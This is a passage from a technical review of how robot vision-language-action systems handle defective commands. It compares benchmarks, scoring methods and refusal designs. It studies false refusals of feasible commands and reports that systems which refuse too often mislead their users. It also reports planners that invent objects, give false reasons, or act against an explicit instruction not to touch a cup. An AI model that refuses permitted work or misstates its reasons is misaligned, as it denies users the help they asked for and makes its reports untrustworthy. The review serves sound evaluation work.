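| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 12.1% | 16.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 84.5% | 79.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 74.5% | 66.0% | 40.1% | 49.4% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 45.5% | 45.2% | 68.6% | 20.8% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 93.8% | 76.8% | 79.4% | 59.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 78.8% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 81.9% | 76.4% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 71.5% | 60.2% | 52.2% | 54.0% |
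| Average | 90.4% | 69.9% | 64.3% | 51.0% | 46.6% |

Self-contradictory commands made the least difference on average, and the contradictions barely changed π0.5's behavior. Commands that were physically impossible or assumed a false arrangement of objects disrupted the models more but still didn't stop the arms. Target approach averaged 94% for self-contradictory commands, 92% for missing objects, and about 80% for the other two families, while action suppression stayed between 11% and 13% for all four.

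OpenVLA's completion rate fell the most, by 56.2 points overall, but this may not mean that it was refusing. Its success on LIBERO-Goal also collapsed when Pugacheva and colleagues added a remark about gloomy weather, so any odd wording might have had a similar effect. Hou and colleagues examined the cases in which a model completed the reference run but failed after the defective command. In those cases, OpenVLA's gripper still made 68.7% of its usual approach to the target, and its movements were only 37.0% weaker. Across the eight models, the average approach in such failures ranged from 58.6% to 74.1%, and movements were on average 13.3% to 37.0% weaker.

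The researchers call this pattern "Failed Persistence", meaning that the robot keeps pursuing the invalid task and then fails at it. They say it doesn't describe every failure, and the scores vary widely between episodes. Some of the suppression may not be restraint, because an arm that drops the bowl and then hovers until time runs out also lowers its average movement.

Not every completion in the table is reckless. If a command misstates the position of the only bowl, the speaker may still have wanted that bowl moved. When a command has several steps, carrying out the feasible part can bring the arm close to its usual target. These measures work best on single-step commands where nothing in the scene could serve the speaker's purpose.

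### What published refusal scores leave out

Systems that can refuse are also hard to score. RAMA, from Song and colleagues, puts a defective command before five valid ones, but its success rates count only the valid ones. If a robot reaches for an orange block that isn't there, closes its gripper on nothing and returns, it has failed to refuse, but its score may not drop. A robot that refuses correctly and then fails the next task gets no credit for the refusal.

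RAMA's main result looks different when compared with results from the same test without the defective commands. The table shows the average number of valid tasks, out of five, that each system completed in a row. Both versions of the test used reworded instructions.

| System | No defective command | Defective command first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o screening commands for 3D Diffuser Actor | 1.42 | 1.30 |
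| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA leads by 0.96 tasks when a defective command comes first and by 1.06 when there isn't one. Its advantage therefore seems to come from understanding reworded valid commands, and the scores are not evidence that it refuses better than GPT-4o. (The 1.42 is the score of 3D Diffuser Actor alone, so using it here means assuming that GPT-4o would have let every valid command through.) In the breakdown by defect type, RationalVLA did worst after motion defects, but Song and colleagues again measured how many later tasks it completed, not the share of commands it refused.

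Hsieh and colleagues do score the response to the defective command, and then average it with success on valid commands. For each of nine RLBench tasks, the overall score of Instruct-Verify-and-Act is

(false premises handled correctly + valid commands completed) / 2

On the task of closing a jar, it handled every false premise correctly but never closed the jar, for an overall score of 50%. A robot that refused every command would get the same score, as long as it suggested the right object when the scoring required a suggestion. LLARVA, the model it was built from, completed 88% of valid commands to slide a block but caught no false premises, and scored 44%. A robot that never carries out a valid command can therefore score higher than one that carries out 88% of them.

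The paper gives separate figures for each task, so readers can undo the averaging, but they can't recover the false refusal rate. Instruct-Verify-and-Act completed about 43% of valid commands, and the score for the rest doesn't distinguish refusing a valid command from accepting it and failing. LLARVA could not refuse commands and completed about 39%, so most of Instruct-Verify-and-Act's failures on valid commands were probably due to poor execution rather than false refusals. Small differences between tasks don't mean much because each task had only 25 episodes and one random seed.

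An average like this can also rise while a system fulfills fewer feasible requests. *Cartender* (2026), a study of vehicles that follow spoken-style requests, tested a gate that weakens the influence of requests that don't fit the scene. The share of infeasible requests that the vehicle acted on fell from 53.4% to 14.2%, and the share of feasible requests it fulfilled fell from 61.6% to 43.8%. The average of the two success rates, for fulfilling feasible requests and not acting on infeasible ones, rose from 54.1% to 64.8%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what share of requests are infeasible, and weighting the two rates equally amounts to assuming that half are.

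It is better to score matched pairs, giving the robot a point only if it refuses the defective command and accepts the feasible one paired with it. A robot that refuses everything or obeys everything then scores zero, and one that decides by tossing a coin scores about 25%, instead of the 50% it would get if each command were scored separately. Accepting the feasible command should count even if the robot then fails at the task. Task success should be reported separately, so that a failure caused by a weak grip isn't counted as poor judgement.

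ELLSA has the simplest published score. Wang and colleagues report that it rejected all 160 defective commands in their test, but they don't give separate counts for what it said and what its arm did. Their closest check for false refusals measured whether ELLSA started acting at the right moment after a valid spoken command. It did so between 96.4% and 100% of the time in the four LIBERO groups. The few misses could be late starts or refusals. The tasks were also standard LIBERO ones, so the figure doesn't show how often ELLSA would refuse a feasible request it hadn't practised.

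### How much 160 out of 160 proves

A perfect score on a finite test is compatible with a system that sometimes fails. When a robot refuses all *n* defective commands, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

n / (n + 1.96²)

For ELLSA, the lower end of the interval is 160 / 163.84, or about 97.7%, so it could plausibly miss one defective command in 43. Each of the four types of defective command has only 40 commands, which lowers that figure to 40 / 43.84, or about 91.2%. The result is therefore consistent with ELLSA missing one impossible movement in 11. For a lower end of 99%, a robot would have to refuse 381 defective commands without a miss.

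Even this interval assumes that the test commands are drawn independently from those the robot will meet. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both ELLSA's test commands and its training commands. If Gemini tends to repeat certain phrasings, ELLSA may have learned them, and the interval can't account for that.

Jang and colleagues expected starting states from the same task to produce similar results, so they calculated most of their intervals by resampling whole tasks first and then states within them. Their GR00T policy completed a task in 63.0% of episodes with empty instructions, and this method gave an interval of 54.0% to 71.5%. Treating all 200 episodes as independent would have given roughly 56% to 69%. The difference would be much larger if a tester ran ten impossible commands twenty times each and counted the runs as 200 independent trials, because the robot would have faced only ten different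 commands.

### When most commands are feasible

Refusal tests usually contain plenty of defective commands, and homes probably don't. Suppose a robot refuses 95% of defective commands and 15% of feasible ones, and 2% of the commands it receives are defective. Out of 1,000 commands:

- 20 are defective, and it refuses 19 of them
- 980 are feasible, and it refuses 147 of them

The robot refuses 166 times, and 19 of those refusals (11%) are correct. Someone who gave it 50 commands a day would get roughly seven needless refusals and one correct one, and would soon stop believing any of them.

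In general, if *r* is the share of defective commands that the robot refuses, *f* the share of feasible commands that it refuses, and *d* the share of all commands that are defective, then

share of refusals that are right = r × d / (r × d + f × (1 − d))

| Share of commands that are defective | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 86% |

The robot is identical in every row. A test with equal numbers of defective and feasible commands would make it look quite trustworthy.

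Nobody has published a good estimate of *d* for household robots, and the 2% is only an assumption. If *d* were as high as 32.4%, the share of questions that Wu and colleagues judged a robot should decline, about 75% of the same robot's refusals would be correct. The best a tester can do for now is publish *r* and *f* separately, so that anyone who can estimate *d* for their own users can calculate what share of refusals would be correct.

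When defective commands are rare, the share of refusals that are right depends far more on *f* than on *r*. With *d* at 2%, raising *r* from 95% to 100% barely changes that share. To make half of its refusals right, the robot would have to cut *f* from 15% to about 1.9%. Confirming such a low rate requires many feasible commands. A robot that accepts all 25 feasible commands in a small test could still have a false refusal rate of 13%, and the upper end of the interval falls to 2% only after 189 acceptances with no refusals. A test set should therefore contain at least as many feasible controls as defective commands, and preferably several times as many.

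### What a refusal result should report

At a minimum, a published result should include:

- **Words and movement.** For each type of defective command, how often the robot said no and held still, said no and moved, held still silently, and moved without saying no. For a policy that can't speak, the last two are enough.
- **The rule for holding still.** The distance threshold, the length of the episode, and whether touching an object counts as moving.
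- **Unrequested tasks.** How often the robot completed any task in the scene, and not just the one the tester had in mind.
- **False refusals.** How often the robot refused a feasible control, separately from how often it accepted one and failed.
- **Pairs.** How often it refused the defective command and accepted its matched control.
- **Sample size.** The number of different commands, scenes and random seeds, with a confidence interval for each rate that allows for repeats.
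- **The exact input.** The text that reached the model, including anything the software added or put in place of an empty instruction.

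## Ways to make a robot refuse, and what each achieved

None of the six ordinary policies that Jang and colleagues tested ever held still, so a robot needs something extra to be able to refuse. Some teams have trained a model on impossible commands. Others have put a VLM in front of the policy to screen commands, or tried to add a way to stop to a policy that already works. Several of these methods produce many refusals, but few of the studies measured how many valid commands the robot also refused.

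### RationalVLA's reject token

RationalVLA joins two existing models: LLaVA, an open VLM with seven billion parameters, and 3D Diffuser Actor, the policy that moves the arm. Song and colleagues added two tokens to LLaVA's vocabulary, one meaning "act" and one meaning "reject". The system handles a command in four steps:

1. LLaVA receives the command and a picture of the scene.
2. It writes a short reply, such as "Sure, I will" or "Sorry, I can not" followed by the command, and ends with one of the two tokens.
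3. After an act token, a small network converts LLaVA's internal state at that token into a list of numbers. The policy receives this list in place of the written command.
4. After a reject token, the policy receives a list of zeros, which stops the arm.

LLaVA runs less often than the policy, so the arm may make many movements on the strength of one decision.

For training data, the researchers attached defective commands to ordinary CALVIN recordings and mixed them with the originals in a ratio of three to seven. They trained LLaVA alone for 5,000 iterations and then both models together for 30,000. The quantity they minimised was

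L = L_policy + 100 × L_LLM + L_CLIP

L_policy measures the error in the arm's movements, and L_LLM measures the error in the written reply, including its final token. L_CLIP equals 1 − cos(g, z), where z is the list of numbers passed to the policy and g is a numerical encoding of the task description. This term keeps z close to the kind of text signal that the policy could already follow. Without it, the average number of valid tasks completed in a row fell from 2.26 to 1.04. The weight of 100 is used because LLaVA needs a lot of training to use two new tokens. As written, the policy term covers only the act token, so the system learns to refuse mainly by learning which token to write.

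Most of RationalVLA's lead over the GPT-4o screen (2.26 tasks against 1.30) comes from its better grasp of reworded valid commands, and the scores on the first valid task make this clearer:

| System | First task, no defective command | First task, after a defective command |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffuser Actor alone | 65.2% | 43.7% |
| RoboFlamingo alone | 62.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o screen with 3D Diffuser Actor | 65.2% | 64.3% |
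| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% |

In the second column, the two policies without a screen both lost many points, even though the researchers had trained them to stay still on defective commands. RationalVLA lost 6.6 points and the GPT-4o screen lost 0.9. The researchers assumed that GPT-4o let through every valid command in the first column. If so, it protected the scene at least as well as the reject token did.

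RationalVLA did best after out-of-context commands and worst after commands with motion defects, which Song and colleagues attribute to how deceptive the latter are. The design may also contribute, because the arm's joint readings go to the policy, while LLaVA, which chooses the token, gets only a picture and a sentence. LLaVA would have to judge the arm's reach from the picture.

In trials with a real six-jointed arm, the researchers paired a defective command with a valid one and ran each of three pairs 20 times. RationalVLA succeeded in 80.0% of trials, the GPT-4o screen in 8.3%, and 3D Diffuser Actor alone in none. The gaps were nearly as wide in separate trials with reworded valid commands and no defective ones, where RationalVLA scored 85.0% and the other two scored 16.7% each. The weaker systems mostly failed because they couldn't follow the wording. RationalVLA did best, at 90%, on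 the pair that began with the watermelon out of reach. This is encouraging for motion defects, but it involves one object in one position, and the valid task that followed was stacking bowls, which the robot already did well.

### ELLSA's two experts

ELLSA has a speech expert, which handles sound and text, and an action expert, which handles images and movement. Wang and colleagues built the speech expert from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and the action expert from an existing VLA.

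The experts share information through attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs how much each earlier token matters to the next. Both experts have 32 layers of the same width, and at each layer they store what they have processed in a common memory. When someone asks for an apple, the speech expert can therefore use the image tokens that the action expert processed, even though the speech expert's earlier training included no images.

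ELLSA works in one-second blocks. In each, it takes in a second of sound and the current camera images, then outputs up to eight text tokens and one second of movement. It can also fill the movement slot with placeholder tokens that keep the arm still, so it can explain a refusal without moving. At eight tokens a second, a 24-token reply takes three seconds.

The researchers first trained the experts separately, then together for 500 steps on a mixture of tasks that included 1,693 refusals and 3,386 ordinary robot recordings. The finished system refused all 160 defective commands in the test. It also completed 89.4% of ordinary LIBERO tasks from spoken commands, about 6% less in relative terms than the action expert achieved alone. A single network trained for both speech and movement averaged about 70% on the same tasks, so keeping the experts separate seems to preserve their skills.

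It is harder to tell whether ELLSA refuses so well because of the shared attention, since the researchers didn't test the single network on defective commands. They also didn't train a version of ELLSA without the refusal examples, which would have shown how many valid commands it fails to carry out because of them.

If ELLSA starts on a command it should have refused, the user can still interrupt with a phrase such as "hold it right there", and it should reply "Action Cancelled" and stop. It responded correctly to 94.3% of such interruptions. The test used new recordings of the ten phrases ELLSA was trained on, so the result doesn't show whether it would stop if a startled user shouted something else.

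### Instruct-Verify-and-Act

Hsieh and colleagues started from LLARVA, a VLA that predicts the arm's next movements and the gripper's future path across the image. They kept its image and language encoders fixed and trained the part that produces the output on 800 recordings for each of nine RLBench tasks. About 20% of the recordings contained an absurd request, such as one to open an elephant. About 65% contained a plausible request for an absent object, but only in a tenth of their steps.

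The model therefore sees nearly the same picture with a true premise at one step and a false one at the next, and has to move in one case and correct the user in the other. This encourages it to compare the command with the scene. Some words used in false premises also appear in valid commands, so the model can't simply learn to reject them. For example, "safe" makes a false premise in the jar-closing scene, but putting money in a safe is one of the nine valid tasks. The model could still learn to reject "elephant", which appears in none of the valid tasks.

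At test time, the researchers parsed the model's written reply to see whether it accepted the command. If it did, the arm carried out the predicted movements, and RLBench's detector checked the result.

| Task | Plausible absent object handled | Absurd object handled | Valid commands completed | Valid commands completed by LLARVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat off grill | 100% | 100% | 16% | 4% |
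| Open drawer | 100% | 80% | 32% | 40% |
| Push buttons | 100% | 100% | 36% | 32% |
| Put money in safe | 100% | 100% | 28% | 40% |
| Reach and drag | 100% | 100% | 60% | 44% |
| Slide block | 100% | 100% | 92% | 88% |
| Sweep to dustpan | 100% | 100% | 88% | 60% |
| Turn tap | 100% | 80% | 32% | 40% |
| Close jar | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

LLARVA caught none of the false premises. The paper reports a 97.78% detection rate for absurd objects, but the scores in the table average 95.6%. The higher figure is the average across both types of false premise.

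The only misses were on absurd requests, which ought to be easier. This may be chance, since there were only 25 episodes per task, or it may be because fewer of the training recordings contained absurd requests. The test is also narrow, which is a larger weakness. The commands follow a fixed pattern ("The task is close the blue safe"), the scenes are simulated, and the model had trained on all nine tasks. A robot that has learned to spot a missing jar in one of these scenes may do much worse in a real kitchen.

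### A VLM as the screen

RationalVLA, ELLSA and Instruct-Verify-and-Act all needed training on defective commands. A general VLM might be able to reject such commands without it, and an engineer could put one in front of any policy. RoboAbstention tests this ability using photographs, without a robot arm. Yeke and colleagues asked each model what it would do, and a grading model classified each answer as a plan or a refusal, counting requests for clarification as refusals.

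The models answered most commands with a plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 39.0% of the 6,069 commands, the highest share among the six main models, and Qwen 3.5 27B declined 9.2%, the lowest. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed to plan for robots, declined only 16.5%.

| What is wrong with the command | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
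| Missing referent | 75.2% | 59.4% | 31.7% | 10.4% |
| Ambiguous referent | 6.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Underspecified intent | 20.5% | 23.7% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Subjective intent | 31.8% | 30.6% | 60.3% | 16.9% |
| Physical infeasibility | 26.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Missing capability | 44.8% | 17.9% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Contradiction | 36.3% | 26.5% | 16.6% | 29.0% |
| Goal already met | 28.5% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 3.6% |
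| All commands | 39.0% | 26.4% | 16.5% | 12.9% |

Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family were no better at refusing, and more reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 14.2% of commands without extra reasoning and 9.8% at the highest setting. For commands involving missing objects, its refusal rate fell from 12.7% to 4.6%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps a model find a workaround. Newer models are now available and may score differently.

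The researchers also had a language model sort the roughly 5,300 plans that GPT-5.4 should not have made. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 picked one of several possible targets without asking, such as the wooden block on the right. In 702 cases it treated an object it couldn't be sure of as clearly visible, and in 430 it invented an object, such as a red card beside a box. In some smaller groups, it proposed squeezing objects to find out whether they were soft, although the robot has no sense of touch, or pushing a cup with a cloth after being told not to touch the cup. The counts are rough because the groups overlap.

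Some of these plans would be acceptable in a home. In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 planned to look for the missing object and pick it up if it appeared. For a robot that can move around, that is often better than refusing.

The original prompt doesn't mention refusal. Yeke and colleagues tried three changes to it on 1,000 of the commands. In the first, they told the model that it could decline and listed when it should. In the second, they gave it an example of each category, plus one feasible command. In the third, they did both.

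| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Rules for declining | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Rules and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

Adding a few paragraphs of rules to the prompt raised Gemini's refusal rate from 18.2% to 93.6%, so the low scores came largely from models that were able to refuse but didn't treat refusal as an option. However, the robot should refuse every command in the benchmark, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, and Yeke and colleagues didn't measure false refusals. The rules also correspond closely to the benchmark's eight categories, so they gave the models advance information about the kinds of problem in the test. Anyone planning to use such a screen in a home should first run the same prompts on several hundred feasible commands. This would take little effort, and without it we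 can't tell whether a screen that scores 93.6% is excellent or useless.

### Telling a policy to hold still

A few sentences changed the VLMs a lot, and Jang and colleagues tried a similar approach with a policy. They put the words "if no task is given do not move" in front of each instruction, but the arm still moved in every episode, whether the rest of the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx".

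The prefix also did some harm. Three of the six policies completed more unrequested tasks with it, and SmolVLA's success rate on valid instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.

Hou and colleagues used a fuller prompt, which asked the model to check the task's premises and not to act if it found a conflict. With this prompt, four of their eight policies approached the original target less closely, and four reduced the size of their movements more. No policy changed in the intended direction on all four measures of movement. π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often after defective commands, but its success on valid commands fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt reduced success more on valid commands than on defective ones for both models, so it wasn't producing refusals.

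Training probably explains the contrast with VLMs. A VLM has learned to follow conditions stated in text, and it can decline just by writing a different sentence. In a policy's training data, every sentence names a task and is paired with a movement. Jang and colleagues conclude that the policies processed the prefix as part of the task description, because in most of them the prefix changed which unrequested task the arm carried out. They tried only one wording, but the two studies together cover most of the widely used open policies.

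An even simpler safeguard is to block all movement when no command has arrived. Jang and colleagues point out that this would not block "do something" or "xxx", which led to about as many unrequested tasks as an empty instruction did.

### Checking whether the words change the movement

Their second method, the action-difference gate, worked much better. It uses the policy's own output to test whether an instruction means anything to it:

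1. At the start of an episode, the policy produces a short sequence of movements for the given instruction.
2. It produces another from the same image and random seed, but with an empty instruction.
3. A program measures the distance *d* between the two, after scaling each dimension of movement by how much it usually varies.
4. If *d* is above a threshold τ, the policy carries on. Otherwise the arm holds still for the whole episode.

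To set τ, the researchers took 50 starting states and ran the policy ten times on each with the same valid instruction, changing only the random seed. This gave 2,250 distances between pairs of runs. They set τ at the 95th percentile of these distances, so a larger distance is unlikely to be random noise.

For the GR00T policy they had trained themselves, τ was 1.179. The median distance for valid instructions was 2.670, well above τ, while the medians for "do something" (0.227) and "xxx" (0.175) were well below it. The table below gives the results for all six policies, with the range over empty, neutral and nonsense instructions in the last column.

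| Policy | Valid tasks completed, unchanged | With the prefix | With the gate | Held still on non-commands with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, trained by the researchers | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 98.5–100% |
| GR00T N1.7, official version | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 99.0–100% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% | 66.0–100% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96.0–100% |
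| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 100% |

This is one of the few methods with a directly measured false refusal rate. The gate wrongly stopped 0% to 5% of valid instructions for five of the policies, and 22% for π0.5. Most of π0.5's false refusals involved three tasks, including the one it usually performed when the instruction was empty. That makes sense, because telling a policy to put the bowl on the plate changes very little if it already does so by default.

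The gate works only at the start. By step 75, the movements for different valid instructions were so similar that 94.6% of pairs fell within the threshold, so a gate applied then would block nearly every instruction. When the gate holds the arm still, it also opens the gripper. This is harmless in these tests, but it would make the robot drop a mug it was already carrying.

The gate's main limitation for defective commands is that it detects whether the words affect the movement, and an impossible command can easily affect it. "Eat the cream cheese" might well send the arm towards the cream cheese, which would produce a large distance and open the gate. Jang and colleagues didn't test the gate on impossible commands, so how often this happens is unknown.

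### Training a policy to hold still

For the third method, the researchers changed the training data. They fine-tuned GR00T on 200 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. Each time a sample was drawn, its instruction had a 15% chance of being replaced with an empty string, random letters or one of eight neutral sentences. When the instruction was replaced, the correct output was no movement. They trained three versions that differed only in the random seed.

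None of the three versions completed a task in 1,800 episodes with empty, neutral or nonsense instructions, and they touched nothing in at least 98% of those episodes. Success on valid commands stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%. The versions differed widely on a stricter test, which required the arm to stay within 5 cm of its starting point. Depending on the input, one passed in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, another in 25% to 81%, and the worst in 1% to 57%. The arm drifted because tiny movements added up over 300 steps. A drift of 8 cm is about a quarter of a millimetre per step, so rounding very small movements down to zero might fix this.

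All three versions failed more seriously when commands named absent objects, such as "open the refrigerator door" in a kitchen without a refrigerator. They moved every time and completed some unrequested task in 66% to 70% of episodes, compared with 63.5% for the version without hold-still training.

The training data explain this quite well. The robot moved in every example where the sentence looked like a task, and stayed still only when the input looked like something else. A policy could fit all these examples by learning to move whenever the words resemble a task, without comparing them to the picture. One of the absent-object commands, about putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, was even a valid instruction in the LIBERO tasks NVIDIA had used to train the starting model.

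The obvious remedy is for the training data to include task-like commands that the scene makes impossible, as it does for RationalVLA, ELLSA and Instruct-Verify-and-Act. Their much better results suggest that this works, although nobody has tried it on GR00T under the same test. However, the model may again learn which words are forbidden. Testers can check for this by comparing the robot with a filter that Jang and colleagues describe, which accepts a sentence only if it contains a manipulation verb and otherwise uses only words from the scene. If the robot refuses no more accurately than the filter, its training has achieved little more than a word list could.

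### A separate screen or a decision in the acting model

Researchers disagree about which part of the system should decide whether to refuse a command. Song and colleagues argue against a separate screen because it can block a command but can't help the policy interpret one. A screen might recognize "Citrullus lanatus" as watermelon but still pass the Latin name to a policy that doesn't recognize it. In RationalVLA, the model that judges the command also gives the policy its goal, so its interpretation of the command reaches the policy.

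This is a good argument for combining the two to follow valid commands. It has little bearing on refusal, where the GPT-4o screen did well in the paper's own results despite no training on defective commands. A screen could also avoid the problem by rewriting the command in familiar words before passing it on, but the paper's comparison doesn't include one that does this.

Jang and colleagues object to screens for a different reason. They argue that a robot's movements should follow from an explicit judgement about what it is about to do and whether to start. They want the acting model to produce that judgement for every input, so that anyone can trace a movement back to it. A screen judges the command without information about what the policy will do with it, so it may correctly approve "pick up the blue mug" while the arm heads for the bowl. A screen that decides only once also leaves the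 policy unsupervised for the rest of the task, when somebody may take the mug away. The researchers present the explicit judgement as a requirement they have adopted, and none of the policies they tested meets it.

They contrast their proposal with designs that make a separate decision before execution. They put RationalVLA's reject token in this group, along with Singh and colleagues' *BOKBO* and Izzo and colleagues' *Act, Think or Abstain*, two 2026 systems that add a layer that either executes or abstains. ELLSA comes closer to what they want because it chooses words and movements together every second.

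On present evidence, a screen is the better starting point for most builders. It doesn't change the policy's skills, works with policies that can't generate language, and can be replaced when a better VLM comes out. Prompting a VLM to act as a screen takes an afternoon, whereas training RationalVLA took 36 hours on eight high-end processors. VLMs tend to judge the arm's physical limits poorly, but a program that calculates reach can do that part of the checking. The case for a built-in decision is stronger for long tasks and changing scenes, where the robot has to keep checking.

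A robot could use both a screen and a policy that can refuse, but it would then refuse more valid commands. Suppose each catches 90% of defective commands and refuses 5% of valid ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would miss only 1% of defective commands, but they would refuse nearly 10% of valid ones. If 2% of commands are defective, the share of refusals that are correct would fall from 27% with one check to 17% with both.

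A fair comparison would test one policy on the same matched pairs of commands, once with a prompted model screening the commands and once after training the policy on impossible commands. Song and colleagues came closest because both of their systems used 3D Diffuser Actor, but they counted completed tasks rather than refusals.

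## Marking the stated reason against the facts

ELLSA refused all 160 defective commands in its test, and Wang and colleagues expected it to justify each refusal. They did not formally assess the justifications because they wanted to keep the evaluation simple. They report only that most seemed reasonable, which could mean anywhere from 81 to 159 of the 160.

The same paper also gives a rough idea of how well ELLSA describes a scene. While the arm was working, the researchers asked ELLSA questions such as "Where is the black bowl now?", each with two or three possible answers. It got 82.5% right. Many answers depended on how far the task had progressed, which is probably harder to judge than the colour of a plate. But ELLSA made these errors even though it had trained on questions of this kind, so some of its reasons for refusing are probably false too.

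There is even less evidence about the other two systems that researchers trained to refuse. RationalVLA's training template is an apology that gives no cause, so there is no stated reason to mark. Hsieh and colleagues gave Instruct-Verify-and-Act a point for any explicit refusal of an absurd request, and for choosing the right replacement object when the request was plausible. If the robot said it saw no safe and asked "Do you mean jar?", they would mark only the jar, so a reply that wrongly named a tree as the missing object would apparently have scored the same.

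A refusal therefore needs a second mark for whether the stated reason is accurate. A reason is accurate if it is true of the scene and the robot and is enough to rule out the command.

### Splitting a reply into claims

A grader can mark a reason in four steps:

1. List the separate claims in the reply.
2. Check each claim against a record of the scene and the robot, and label it true, false or undecided.
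3. Decide whether the true claims together rule the command out.
4. Accept the reason only if they do and none of the claims is false.

"The only mug here is blue, and it's next to the plate" contains three claims: there is exactly one mug, it is blue, and it is next to the plate. A question can contain a claim too. For example, "Do you mean the jar?" implies that there is a jar.

*IntroConformal* (2026), a method for checking VLM answers, includes a prompt for the first step, splitting an answer into claims. Each claim must state one fact, make sense by itself and add nothing to the original. Two of the prompt's other rules would cause problems with refusals. One removes hedges, so "there doesn't seem to be a banana" becomes "there is no banana", and a robot that was rightly cautious is marked wrong if the banana is in a closed drawer. The other drops interpretive claims that can't be verified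 from the image alone. A grader could easily drop "the sponge is out of my reach" under this rule, because a photograph of the table doesn't show how far the arm extends.

For the second step, *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) uses three labels: the image supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't provide enough evidence. Other schemes disagree about how to treat claims of the third kind. Under the prompt in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a model must flag anything that the image doesn't clearly support, while under the one in *HalluWord* (2026), it must not flag a detail merely because it is hard to verify. If a robot describes a mug as empty and the picture shows the mug only from the side, the claim is flagged under the first rule but not under the second. Labelling the claim undecided is fairer, and a large number of undecided claims shows that the tester needs to record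 more about the scene.

*HalluWord* also tells its graders not to assume that a question's premises are true. This matters for refusals because a command about a red mug could lead a careless grader to assume the mug exists.

In a simulator, the object list is the record of what is present. For photographs, the annotators in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) worked from captions and a list of objects with their locations. They checked which objects were present and how many there were, then the objects' colours, positions and actions, and any visible text.

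A robot's stated reason must be checked against a record that does not come from the robot. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built a wheelchair-mounted arm that explains why it can't do something by consulting its own database and its model of the current scene. They point out that such a model may show an appliance as open when it is closed. If the robot then says "the microwave is open", it reports its model faithfully, but the reason is false. A grader who checked the statement against the same model would pass it.

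The grader should also mark what the user hears, not any hidden reasoning. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs flawed questions and compared the reasoning of five models with their final answers. On average, a model's answer did not mention 46% of the errors it had identified in its reasoning.

### Why counting invented objects isn't enough

Researchers already have ways to measure how often a model invents objects. CHAIR, from 2018, is the number of invented objects in a text divided by the number of objects it mentions. With POPE, from 2023, researchers ask a model whether particular objects are present. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapted both to language models that plan for household robots, and tested the models on tasks and scenes that did not match. With ordinary prompts, 3.7% of the objects that Llama-3-8B-Instruct mentioned were not in the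 scene, compared with 38.5% when everything the task needed was missing.

CHAIR would give very misleading scores for refusals, because a correct refusal often has to name the missing object. "There is no banana" would score 100% for invention, since the only object it mentions isn't in the scene. "I can't, because of the bowl" would score 0% simply because the bowl is there. The grader has to check whether the claim about the banana is true, not just whether "banana" is on a list of objects in the scene.

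Grading is also harder when an object has more than one name. In one of their tests, Chakraborty and colleagues renamed the washing machine "washer" in the scene description and counted "washing machine" as an invented object. That makes sense if a program has to look up the exact name, but a grader should accept either word because a user would.

CHAIR also favours long replies. One invented object gives a score of 50% in a reply that mentions two objects and 10% in a reply that mentions ten, but the user may go looking for the invented object in either case. A plan with no invented objects can still be wrong. For example, when told to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, models turned on the shower instead.

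### The facts that each type needs

The commands in this table refer to the tabletop scene from earlier, with its blue mug, green bowl, apple, two plates, lamp and distant yellow sponge.

| Type and command | What the tester records | Accurate reason | Inaccurate reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual: "Pick up the red mug" | The colour, texture, shape and size of every object of that kind | "The only mug is blue" | "The mug is green" |
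| Semantic: "Put the banana in the bowl" | Every object, including hidden ones, with alternative names | "There is no banana on the table" | "The banana is too far away" |
| Motion: "Put the sponge in the bowl" | The limit that stops the arm, by how much, and the alternatives that the tester has ruled out | "I can't reach the sponge" | "The sponge is too heavy" |
| Out-of-context: "Teach the bowl some geography" | What the command lacks as a task | "A bowl can't learn anything" | "There is no bowl" |

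A robot that calls the blue mug green has correctly noticed that the mug isn't red, but its reason is still false. It helps to record the kind of mistake, because a robot that often gets colours wrong needs a different fix from one that often reports objects that don't exist. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* labels a wrongly described object "mischaracterization" and a non-existent one "invention", with further labels for miscounting and misread text.

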